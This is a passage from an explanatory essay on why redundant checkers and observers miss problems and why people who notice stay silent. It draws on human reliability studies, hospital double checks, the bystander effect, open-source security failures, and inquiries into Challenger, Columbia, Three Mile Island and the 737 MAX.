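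These formulas show how much dependence could matter, but they are not measurements. In a 1980 draft of the handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Swain and Guttmann explain that they chose points roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from independence to certain failure because these gave believable answers. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades. They made a first attempt to estimate the values from the errors of students operating a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. But each pair had at most 16 trials, and in every pair at least one student had failed at both actions, so the estimates are probably too high for actions in general. The estimates also describe successive mistakes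 by one person, not a check by somebody else.

Swain and Guttmann's draft cites an experiment with several inspectors in an electronics factory. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the next two found about 15% more each. If the inspections had been independent, the second and third would have found about 25% and 14% more. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing more. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected repeated checks in a power plant to do worse. For routine tasks, they advised analysts to assume no benefit from any checker after the second.

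Some checks are required by a procedure but never carried out. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector was supposed to watch over an assembler's shoulder as he tightened a part, look up the correct force in his own instructions, and read the meter on the wrench. Instead, the inspector, a friend named Joe, asked the assembler what the setting should be. The assembler told him, then tightened the part while looking at Joe rather than the meter, until Joe said it was fine. The written procedure should have caught about 90% of wrong settings, but in practice nobody was checking.

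Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, think a shared mindset usually links one serious operating error to the next. If operators have misunderstood the situation, their later actions will probably be wrong too, and a new crew that accepts the same explanation may do no better. New information can break the link. In their example, operators at a shut-down reactor disbelieve readings showing that it is losing coolant. If the level keeps falling, the pumps start to malfunction and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge that this would force the operators to reconsider, and therefore treat the next action as independent of the earlier mistake. This is an expert judgment, but it fits the evidence on fixation.

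A checker can get some of the same benefit by using a different method. In Swain and Guttmann's example, someone who adds a column of figures from the top down a second time tends to repeat the original mistake, but is more likely to find it by adding from the bottom up. Neither direction helps if the person has written a 3 that looks like an 8. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, cites a finding that 10–15% of typing errors remain even when typists enter the data twice. He also warns that people who tick "yes" all day will tick it for things that are wrong. He suggests asking how bright a light is instead of whether it is on, because a checker has to look to answer. He gives no measurements of how much this helps.

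### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Other dangerous industries use similar checks. Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that people trust these checks despite a lack of supporting evidence.

The trials show some benefit. In an Australian trial from 1992, Kruse and colleagues had wards for older patients alternate between using one nurse and two to give medication. Nurses made about three errors per 1,000 doses alone and about two in pairs. That reduction of about a third is far smaller than the 90% that an independent checker with a 10% miss rate should achieve.

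Douglass and colleagues planted errors in a 2018 simulation with 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. With double checking, 33% detected a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% with single checking. For a vial of the wrong medicine, the figures were 100% and 54%. The trial was small, so the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a second nurse helps most when the error is visible on the label, since finding a wrong dose requires redoing the calculation.

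Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) describes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in a children's hospital. Nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks but did so independently only 1% of the time. Usually one nurse told the other what to expect. Where the rules required two nurses, these primed checks were not clearly better than a check by one nurse. Independent checks were too rare to evaluate.

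Interviews with intensive-care nurses point to several obstacles to independent checks. According to Human Reliability, the ward's layout can make it hard to find a second person, computer systems get in the way, and routine makes people complacent. A hospital that wants independent checks therefore has to give nurses time to do them, and may do better by requiring them for a few dangerous medicines than for a long list.

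### The smoke-filled room

Observers can also mislead each other without saying anything. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. They compared three conditions:

- Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke.
- When three students sat together, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%.
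- When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% of the students reported it.

If three students had each acted as they would have alone, someone would be expected to report the smoke in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Even if their responses had been completely dependent, so that all three reported it or none did, the expected rate would be 75%. The actual rate was half that. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that being in a group can make each person less likely to respond, as well as making their failures overlap.

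FORRT's *Bystander Effect* gives the two explanations that Latané and Darley proposed for such results. *Diffusion of responsibility* means people feel less need to act because someone else could. *Social inhibition* means other people's presence makes them hesitate, partly because everyone else looks calm. A worried person may keep a straight face while looking around, which others take as evidence that nothing is wrong.

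Latané and Darley reported that students alone typically noticed the smoke within five seconds, while the first person in a group to notice it typically took 20, perhaps because people avoid staring around a room when others are present. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire but something else, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. So the groups did worse at noticing and interpreting the smoke, as well as at reporting it.

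Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, about AI that could match people across most kinds of work. He points out that an alarm bell is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, yet people who would sit through the smoke will get up for the bell. He thinks they hesitate because they fear looking foolish, not because they doubt there is a fire, and that the bell works because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects no comparable signal for advanced AI, so people who are waiting for one will wait too long.

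The students said they had doubted that there was a fire, which counts somewhat against his reading. But people may invent a harmless explanation because they are embarrassed to act, and interviews afterward can't settle whether the doubt or the embarrassment came first.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that concern usually spreads gradually, without a single event that makes it respectable. As evidence builds up, a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, and others join them over time. She cites the ozone hole and early worries about genetic engineering as risks that people took seriously without such an event. She also notes that people often ignore real fire alarms. She agrees that groups can make people less cautious, but thinks fear of embarrassment is only part of the reason.

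One reader objected that Grace's account cannot explain the poor response to COVID-19 or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Concern that builds gradually can arrive too late, as in these cases, or in time, as in Grace's, but we can't tell from these examples how often each happens. The outcome probably depends on how long people have to detect the problem. Governments had years to respond to the ozone hole, whereas a group in a burning room may have minutes.

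An organisation can easily have observers write down their concerns before they see anyone else's reaction, so that other people's calm doesn't influence their assessments. This might have helped a student who saw the smoke but was waiting for somebody else to look worried, though it would not have helped one who hadn't seen it.

### When extra people make things worse

A team has advantages over separate observers. Gary Klein (2006), in *The strengths and limitations of teams for detecting problems*, notes that its members can watch more signs at once, bring different expertise and reorganise when the situation changes. But he concludes that teams are not necessarily better than individuals at detecting problems, because coordination creates new ways to miss them.

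Nova's *Teams, problem detection and coordination* lists the barriers to problem detection that Klein found. A team member may not pass on a sign because they assume the others already know, and the others may take the silence to mean that nothing has happened. The people who collect information may be too inexperienced to recognise an early sign, while the experts who could see only a summary. Different teams may also hold facts that contradict each other, so nobody compares them. Klein identified these barriers from incidents, so the list shows how teams can fail but not how often they do.

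The political scientist Scott Sagan went further in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, arguing that extra guards can make a site less secure. One reason is that any guard might be a thief or saboteur. By the formula for independent observers, if each guard had a hypothetical 1% chance of being willing to help thieves, the chance that at least one was willing would rise from 1% with one guard to 18% with 20. A single insider can do great harm by switching off an alarm or opening a gate, so the twentieth guard may add more danger than protection.

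Sagan also argued that guards may relax because they expect others to be watching, and that managers may take bigger risks because they believe they have a backup. Swain and Guttmann doubted that carelessness would ever cancel the benefit of a checker. If a checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make more than ten times as many for the result to be worse than having no checker, which seems unlikely. But if the checker catches only 45%, as under high dependence, about 1.8 times as many errors would cancel the benefit. Sagan's worry is therefore most realistic where checking has become a formality but everyone still relies on it.

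### Many eyes on open software

Open-source software should be a good test of whether having many observers makes up for their individual weaknesses, because anyone can read its code. The programmer Eric Raymond argued in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

Heartbleed is the best-known counterexample. This flaw in OpenSSL, a package that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, let an attacker read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A developer introduced it by failing to check a length supplied by the other computer, and the colleague who reviewed the change missed it. The flaw was in public releases from March 2012 until April 2014. Many programmers could have read the code, but very few were working on OpenSSL, and most users trusted it. In the formula, n counts only the people who actually look.

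When people did look closely, Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently at about the same time. Mehta was reading through the code, and the engineers were improving an automated testing tool. Heartbleed shows that making code public doesn't guarantee attention, but it doesn't refute Raymond's claim about what enough attention can achieve.

In *bug bounties*, companies pay outsiders for security flaws they report. Maillart and colleagues analysed 35 such programmes in a 2017 paper that takes its title from Raymond's line. They found that a researcher who had already reported flaws to a programme became less and less likely to find another there, so companies had to keep attracting new people. This is consistent with each person easily seeing some kinds of flaw and having trouble seeing the rest. However, researchers also had a financial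 reason to leave for newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws were still unclaimed, so some of the decline may reflect where they chose to spend their time.

The xz backdoor combined several of these weaknesses. The project had long depended on one overworked maintainer, and people who may have been accomplices urged him to accept help. He accepted it from "Jia Tan", so the additional observer was the attacker, as in Sagan's insider problem. The attacker also put a crucial part of the backdoor only in the packaged releases, so even a hundred people carefully reading the public code repository could not have seen the whole attack.

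Slow logins alerted Andres Freund, and a person could notice them without understanding the code. A project can seek out different views of the software by having some people read the code, others compare the packaged releases with it, and others measure what the finished program does.

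## Whether people who notice speak up

Andres Freund had measurements to show the people he warned about xz, and he did not work for them. Other observers may have less evidence and more to lose. Roberto's *How Great Leaders Prevent Problems Before They Happen* describes a nurse caring for Mary, a patient recovering from a knee replacement. Mary's speech and breathing became slightly laboured. Two hours later she looked uncomfortable and said she was a little more tired than usual. Her oxygen level had dipped slightly, but her blood pressure, heart rate and temperature were normal.

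The nurse thought about calling the doctor but decided against it because she had no firm evidence of an urgent problem and did not want to raise a false alarm. She also knew that a physician's assistant would come round in about an hour. About four hours after the nurse's second check, Mary's heart stopped. A team revived her, but she spent a month longer in hospital than planned.

The nurse had detected a problem, but the earlier a person does so, the less they usually have to show anyone else.

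### Why silence can seem reasonable

Signal detection theory helps explain how someone can notice a problem, care about it and still keep quiet. In this theory, a person flags a problem only when the evidence passes a threshold, which depends partly on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one patient in 100 on a ward is about to deteriorate and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad for the hospital as an unnecessary call. R is then 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1, so the nurse should call unless the evidence clearly suggests that the patient is fine.

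A false alarm, however, has consequences for the nurse herself, because it irritates the doctor and may give her a reputation for fussing. If she therefore considers a miss only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, R rises to about 10. If she also expects the doctor to act on only one call in four, calling would prevent only a quarter of the harm, and R rises to about 40. She then wants evidence 400 times as strong as the hospital would want her to have before calling. Low rank, fear of reprisal and the belief that speaking up won't help can all raise a person's threshold for speaking up in this way, without affecting what they notice.

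### How common silence is

Roberto cites a study in which two-thirds of patients had shown warning signs, such as an abnormal heart rate, in the six hours before a cardiac arrest. Staff told a doctor in only 25% of those cases. In some of the others, staff may not have noticed the signs, rather than noticing them and staying silent. The figure also leaves out patients who avoided an arrest because somebody called a doctor in time, so staff probably called more often than it suggests.

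To find out why people keep quiet, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees studying part-time for a business degree. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses. The table shows the reasons they gave, and most gave more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | People who mentioned it, out of 40 |
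|---|---|
| Their own inexperience, short time in the job or low rank | 13 |
| Fear that others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| An organisation that was not open to upward communication | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| A belief that speaking would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Fear of harming or embarrassing someone else | 8 |
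| An unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

More people mentioned a bad reputation than mentioned punishment, so a rule against sacking people who speak up would remove only some of the reasons for silence. Milliken and colleagues explain that the two fears are connected, because someone known as a troublemaker may lose colleagues' trust and cooperation and then find it hard to do their job.

The 85% figure is the share of people who had ever kept quiet, not the share of problems that went unreported, so it sounds worse than it is. Someone with an independent 90% chance of voicing each concern has an 85% chance of keeping quiet about at least one of 18. The sample was also small, and the volunteers knew that the study was about speaking up. Many of the issues concerned pay or a colleague's competence rather than danger. The interviewers asked about issues that people already thought were important,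 so the answers provide little evidence about hesitation like that of Mary's nurse, who was not sure she had a problem to report.

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some may have been waiting for each other to act, like the students in the smoke-filled room. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three later studies, including a laboratory experiment and a survey of healthcare workers, that linked silence to a sense of powerlessness.

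The NHS Staff Survey (2026) covers England's National Health Service. About 750,000 staff at NHS trusts, which run its hospitals and other services, responded in autumn 2025. Of these, 71% said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55% were confident that their organisation would address them, down from 75% and 60% in 2021. When asked about concerns of any kind, 60% felt safe to speak up and 48% expected their organisation to address the concern. All four results were the lowest in five years.

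The other 29% were not necessarily afraid to report unsafe practice, because some will have given a neutral answer. People who feel secure may also stay silent. Still, the gap between the first two answers suggests that, for many staff, the expectation that nothing will change is a bigger obstacle than fear. A lack of official encouragement doesn't seem to be the problem, since 86% said that their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses. Answers also differ by occupation. The Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS* reports that 81% of nurses and midwives felt secure raising unsafe practice in the 2024 survey.

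### When a senior colleague makes the mistake

Simulations can show what people actually do when a senior colleague makes an error in front of them, while surveys show what they expect to do. In a 2014 trial, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon's behavior encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged others, and the surgeon later made a deliberate mistake. Among the encouraged students, 82% spoke up, compared with 30% of the discouraged ones.

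Random assignment makes it likely that the surgeon's manner caused the difference. But students are at the bottom of the hierarchy and may depend more on encouragement than qualified doctors would. They also knew that no patient was at risk.

Teaching people to speak up had less effect in a 2016 experiment by Raemer and colleagues. They gave some of 71 practising anaesthetists a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation, but those who attended did not challenge their colleagues noticeably more than the others. In discussions afterwards, the anaesthetists said that uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and worry about repercussions had held them back, and a short workshop can do little about any of these. The two experiments differed too much for a direct comparison, but a hospital that wants juniors to speak up should probably start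 with how its senior staff behave.

### Rank in the cockpit

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on the runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM captain was one of the airline's most senior instructors and had recently tested his first officer for the qualification to fly the 747. When the captain first began moving the throttles forward, the first officer told him they did not yet have clearance from air traffic control. The captain stopped and told him to ask for it.

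The controller then gave the crew a route to follow after take-off, but not permission to take off. The captain began the take-off anyway, and this time the first officer did not object. As the aircraft gathered speed, the flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway. The captain answered firmly that it had, and nobody questioned him further.

The captain's seniority is a plausible reason why the first officer, having corrected him once, did not do so again within a minute or so. But the first officer may have believed that they had permission, and Dutch investigators put more weight on ambiguous radio messages than on rank. The engineer clearly had a doubt and voiced it to the one person who could stop the aircraft in time, but he put it as a question that the captain could settle with a word.

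*Crew resource management*, a kind of training that airlines developed after this and other accidents, teaches captains to invite doubts, and junior crew members to state a concern plainly and repeat it if the captain doesn't respond. NASA held an influential workshop on the subject in 1979, and United Airlines began the first comprehensive programme in 1981.

A later review gave good reason to suspect a wider problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, examined 37 major accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors had played a part. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of them, although captains and first officers normally take turns. On those flights, the first officer had to notice and challenge the captain's mistakes. But captains may also choose to fly when conditions are difficult, which would produce the same pattern.

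It is hard to tell whether the training prevents accidents. In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of it. Trainees generally liked the courses, and many learned from them and worked together better in simulators, but the reviewers could not tell whether flying had become safer as a result. Major accidents are too rare to measure safety by, and airlines were improving their aircraft and warning systems over the same period. The training has also not removed the difference between ranks. In Dismukes and Berman's cockpit observations, captains were still much more likely to correct a first officer's deviation than first officers were to correct a captain's.

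### Reporting without punishment

Besides crew resource management, which is for concerns that somebody must voice within seconds, aviation has a channel for concerns that can wait a few days. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hillside in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. The crew reported it and United warned its own pilots, but aviation had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

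The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that seemed unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it so that people do not have to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then send alerts to whoever can fix the hazard.

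Reporters also get some protection from penalties. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports, which shows that many will report their own mistakes if doing so is safe and useful to them.

That number is little help in estimating the share of problems that people report, since nobody knows how many they keep to themselves. The incentive also encourages people to report broken rules more than vaguer worries. The regulator's promise does not protect people from their colleagues' contempt, which Milliken's interviewees feared more often than punishment.

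### A team that any nurse could call

Mary's nurse would have had an easier choice in a hospital with a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team. Staff on an ordinary ward can call the team as soon as a patient meets criteria such as a very fast or slow heart rate, instead of waiting for a cardiac arrest. Many hospitals also let nurses call simply because they are worried. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw et al., 2015) argues that this lets nurses act on an intuition before they can put it into words.

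Roberto and his colleagues studied four American hospitals that adopted such teams early. The teams had learned not to criticise anyone for a false alarm, and nurses said they felt much more comfortable asking for help. One described the change as "the permission the nurses have to call now". All four hospitals reported substantial falls in cardiac arrests and deaths, but they were comparing one period with an earlier one, and other things may have changed in between.

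The MERIT trial in Australia was a stronger test. In *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*, the MERIT study investigators (2005) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. Over six months, they counted the patients who had a cardiac arrest, an unexpected death or an unplanned admission to intensive care. Staff could call the team if they were seriously worried about a patient, even if the patient met none of the other criteria.

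Staff at the hospitals with the new teams made nearly three times as many emergency calls, 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1. But 5.3 patients per 1,000 there had one of the three bad outcomes, compared with 5.9 at the other hospitals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the study across all the hospitals taken together, with and without teams. A hospital that only compared its own results before and after introducing a team could therefore have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway.

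Staff often did not call the team even though they were allowed to. They had called it for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly. In some of the other cases, staff may have noticed the problem and not spoken up. In others, nobody may have measured the patient's vital signs, or a doctor may already have been at the bedside. As in the study of cardiac arrests, the figure leaves out patients whom an early call kept out of intensive care.

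The teams may still work. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and six months is a short time to change habits. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, a later analysis of the same data, found that hospitals had fewer serious events when a larger share of their calls came before an arrest or death. This is consistent with early calls saving lives, but hospitals were not randomly assigned to call early, and those that did may have been better run in other ways. MERIT does show that a hospital can give every nurse the right to call for help and still hear about only a minority of such patients in time.

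### Worry that shows in the records

A nurse in the MERIT hospitals still had to decide to call. The CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) trial tested a way to reveal nurses' worry without asking them to speak up. A worried nurse tends to check a patient more often, sometimes in the middle of the night, and to write more in the record. But *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, a paper by the trial's researchers, explains that colleagues rarely look at those comments.

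Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describe how their system turns these habits into a score. It uses:

- how often nurses record vital signs and add comments to them
- whether they give medicines prescribed for use only when needed, or withhold medicines
- how often they write notes, and what the notes contain

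Every hour, a statistical model estimates the patient's risk from the previous 12 hours of records. The researchers chose a fairly simple model, partly because clinicians wanted to see why a patient had a high score. In older records, the score predicted deterioration about as well as a standard score based on vital signs, but 42 hours earlier.

Nurses and doctors saw the result as a green, yellow or red dot beside the patient's name, and could click it to see the reasons. Yellow mattered most, because staff usually already know that a patient with a red dot is in trouble. The system sounded no alarm and gave only about 2% of patients a red dot, because Rossetti and colleagues worried that staff would otherwise learn to ignore it.

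The trial randomly assigned whole hospital units rather than individual patients, because a doctor who saw scores in one unit might otherwise use that information when treating patients in the comparison group. It lasted a year and covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units across two American health systems. In the comparison units, nurses kept records as usual but nobody saw a score.

The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units with scores, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Peter Liu, who summarised the trial for the medical site JournalFeed, reports an adjusted 36% lower risk of death at any given time (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Patients in the units with scores were also 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. This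 is consistent with staff acting sooner, though some of those patients may have recovered without intensive care.

The trial's researchers also reported that stays were roughly a tenth shorter, but they later corrected the reduction to about 4%. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the corrected figure and still describes a lower risk of death.

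Such a large effect needs confirmation elsewhere, particularly because similar systems have not done as well. Yin and colleagues combined randomised trials of other models that predict deterioration, and their best estimate was that the odds of death were 22% higher with the models. The estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. They point out that an accurate prediction does not help if staff distrust it or already know what it predicts, or if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

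CONCERN may also be hard to copy. In the CODEX Learning Hub's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, says record-keeping varies between hospitals, units and even nurses on the same unit. On a hectic shift, nurses may enter vital signs long after taking them. She also points out that the extra checks may start with someone else, such as a relative who runs out to fetch the nurse. The score therefore measures how closely people are watching a patient, which is related to a nurse's worry but not the same as it.

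The comparison units provide the best evidence about unvoiced concern. Nurses there left the same kinds of traces in the records, but nobody turned them into a score that the whole team could see, and more patients died. The records evidently contained useful information that staff did not act on. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the system as a way to make nurses' instincts visible to everyone caring for the patient.

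It is less clear that silence caused the deaths. Some nurses may have told a doctor who did nothing, and others may have been checking a patient more often without quite realising they were worried. Rossetti and colleagues note that staff make many decisions in conversations that never reach the record, so the data cannot separate these cases. The score may also have helped by combining the work of several nurses across two shifts. Or it may have provided evidence to take to the doctor, which a nurse like Mary's felt she lacked.

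Other workplaces have similar traces. An engineer who is uneasy about a system may rerun a test that has already passed, or check its logs more often than the job requires. An organisation could look for such patterns, but it would have to be careful about who sees them and why. Nurses had little reason to hide that they were checking a patient closely. Staff who fear reprisal might stop making the extra checks if they knew managers were watching for them. The organisation would then lose the warning, and some problems would go unnoticed.

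## What organisations did with early warnings

Even when a nurse calls the doctor, the outcome still depends on what the doctor does next. Official inquiries into disasters give the fullest record of how organisations respond to warnings, because investigators can read internal memos and question the people who received them. Inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles, a nuclear accident and two airliner crashes all found that someone had reported the problem beforehand.

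### Challenger, 1986

Rubber rings called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. A pressure test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under load, although the designers had expected them to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the first warned of "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either memo, and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, apparently never received copies.

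In January 1985, a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the boosters afterwards and found jet-black grease behind one of the rings, which meant hot gas had got past it. In July, he warned Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a joint failure could kill the crew. Thiokol set up a team to fix the joints, but it struggled to get cooperation from the rest of the company, and in October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the team's work with the word "HELP!"

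On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26°F at Challenger's planned launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers told Marshall in a conference call that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided to recommend launching, over the objections of Boisjoly, an engineer, and a colleague. When they rejoined the call, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

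Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the commission that he had decided not to pass the warning up beyond Marshall. Late that night, he and Mulloy telephoned the manager of the shuttle programme about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. One of the booster joints failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that top officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. But those officials were speaking after the accident had killed seven people, and hindsight may have influenced what they said they would have done. In August 1985, NASA headquarters had also received a detailed history of the O-ring damage, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying, and the flights continued.

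### Columbia, 2003

The day after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, engineers reviewing the film saw a large piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so they asked a shuttle manager to get pictures of the wing from the military. Members of a team NASA had set up to assess the damage made two more requests. The team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, asked by email whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

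Two managers contacted the military to request pictures of the shuttle. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. None did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Ham never asked the team analysing the strike. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed it to a colleague instead of sending it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

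Without pictures, the team had to estimate the damage using a program meant for much smaller debris. The foam was about 400 times larger than the standard piece in the program's database. The engineers stressed how uncertain they were, but concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Ham's team heard this conclusion in a short spoken summary, and the meeting's minutes did not mention the strike. Two days later, Rocha himself reported that the last case they had analysed raised no safety issue. But the foam had broken a hole in the front edge of the wing. During the return to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts.

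Ham had also told her team that there was "not much we can do about it". NASA later worked out for the board that the crew could have stayed in orbit until 15 February by resting and saving supplies, and that another shuttle, Atlantis, could have been ready by 10 February if everything had gone well. That rescue would have been difficult, and it required managers to be certain of the damage within about a week of launch. But because they assumed that a remedy was impossible, they saw little reason to look for the damage in time.

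### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. A misleading instrument reading led the operators to think there was plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. They discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was undamaged.

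Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw how serious this could have been. Joseph Kelly proposed clearer instructions for operators in November 1977. In February 1978, Bert Dunn, who was in charge of analysing the emergency cooling system, warned that the same mistake at full power could well have damaged the fuel. He urged the company to tell its customers when operators could safely cut back the pumps.

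The department that would have sent the instructions reasonably wondered whether operators could overfill the system and damage it by keeping the pumps running. In August, a manager there asked another manager, who treated the question as routine and did not settle it. The company had sent no new instructions by 28 March 1979, when a valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was running at 97% of full power. Its operators also cut back the pumps, and about half of the core melted.

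The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found other warnings. An engineer at another power company had worked out that the water-level reading could mislead operators. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had pursued the Davis-Besse incident for months and took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. Dunn's warning stalled because nobody made sure a question was answered, whereas Boisjoly lost an argument with his managers.

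### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

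These concerns stayed inside Boeing. In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that it had found no evidence that the company had told the FAA, the aviation regulator, about the simulator result. Some of the Boeing employees the FAA relied on to check the aircraft on its behalf had known about the result.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. In December, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. This was a far stronger warning than any engineer's question, and it reached the people with the power to ground the aircraft. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and officials judged the risk acceptable for a few more months while Boeing worked on a fix. They let the aircraft keep flying,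 and on 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

### How warning signs become normal

In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official accident reports and found that disasters usually have a long *incubation period*, in which people overlook or misunderstand a growing number of events that conflict with their beliefs about the danger. The period ends when something happens that they can no longer explain away. It lasted at least 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident and more than eight years before the Challenger disaster.

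Turner also noticed that the relevant information is often spread across several organisations. Before Three Mile Island, a manufacturer, a power company and a regulator each employed someone who understood part of the problem. An incubation period may give people a long time to detect a problem, but they can only say when the period began once they know how it ended.

Turner's account doesn't explain why people who see the signs aren't alarmed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed *normalisation of deviance* as an answer in her 1996 book on the Challenger launch. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains that the term means people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal.

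The O-rings are her main example. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When it burned one on the shuttle's second flight, engineers began working out how much damage a ring could survive. By 1984, they had calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a test had shown that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. They therefore accepted some burning as safe, with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed.

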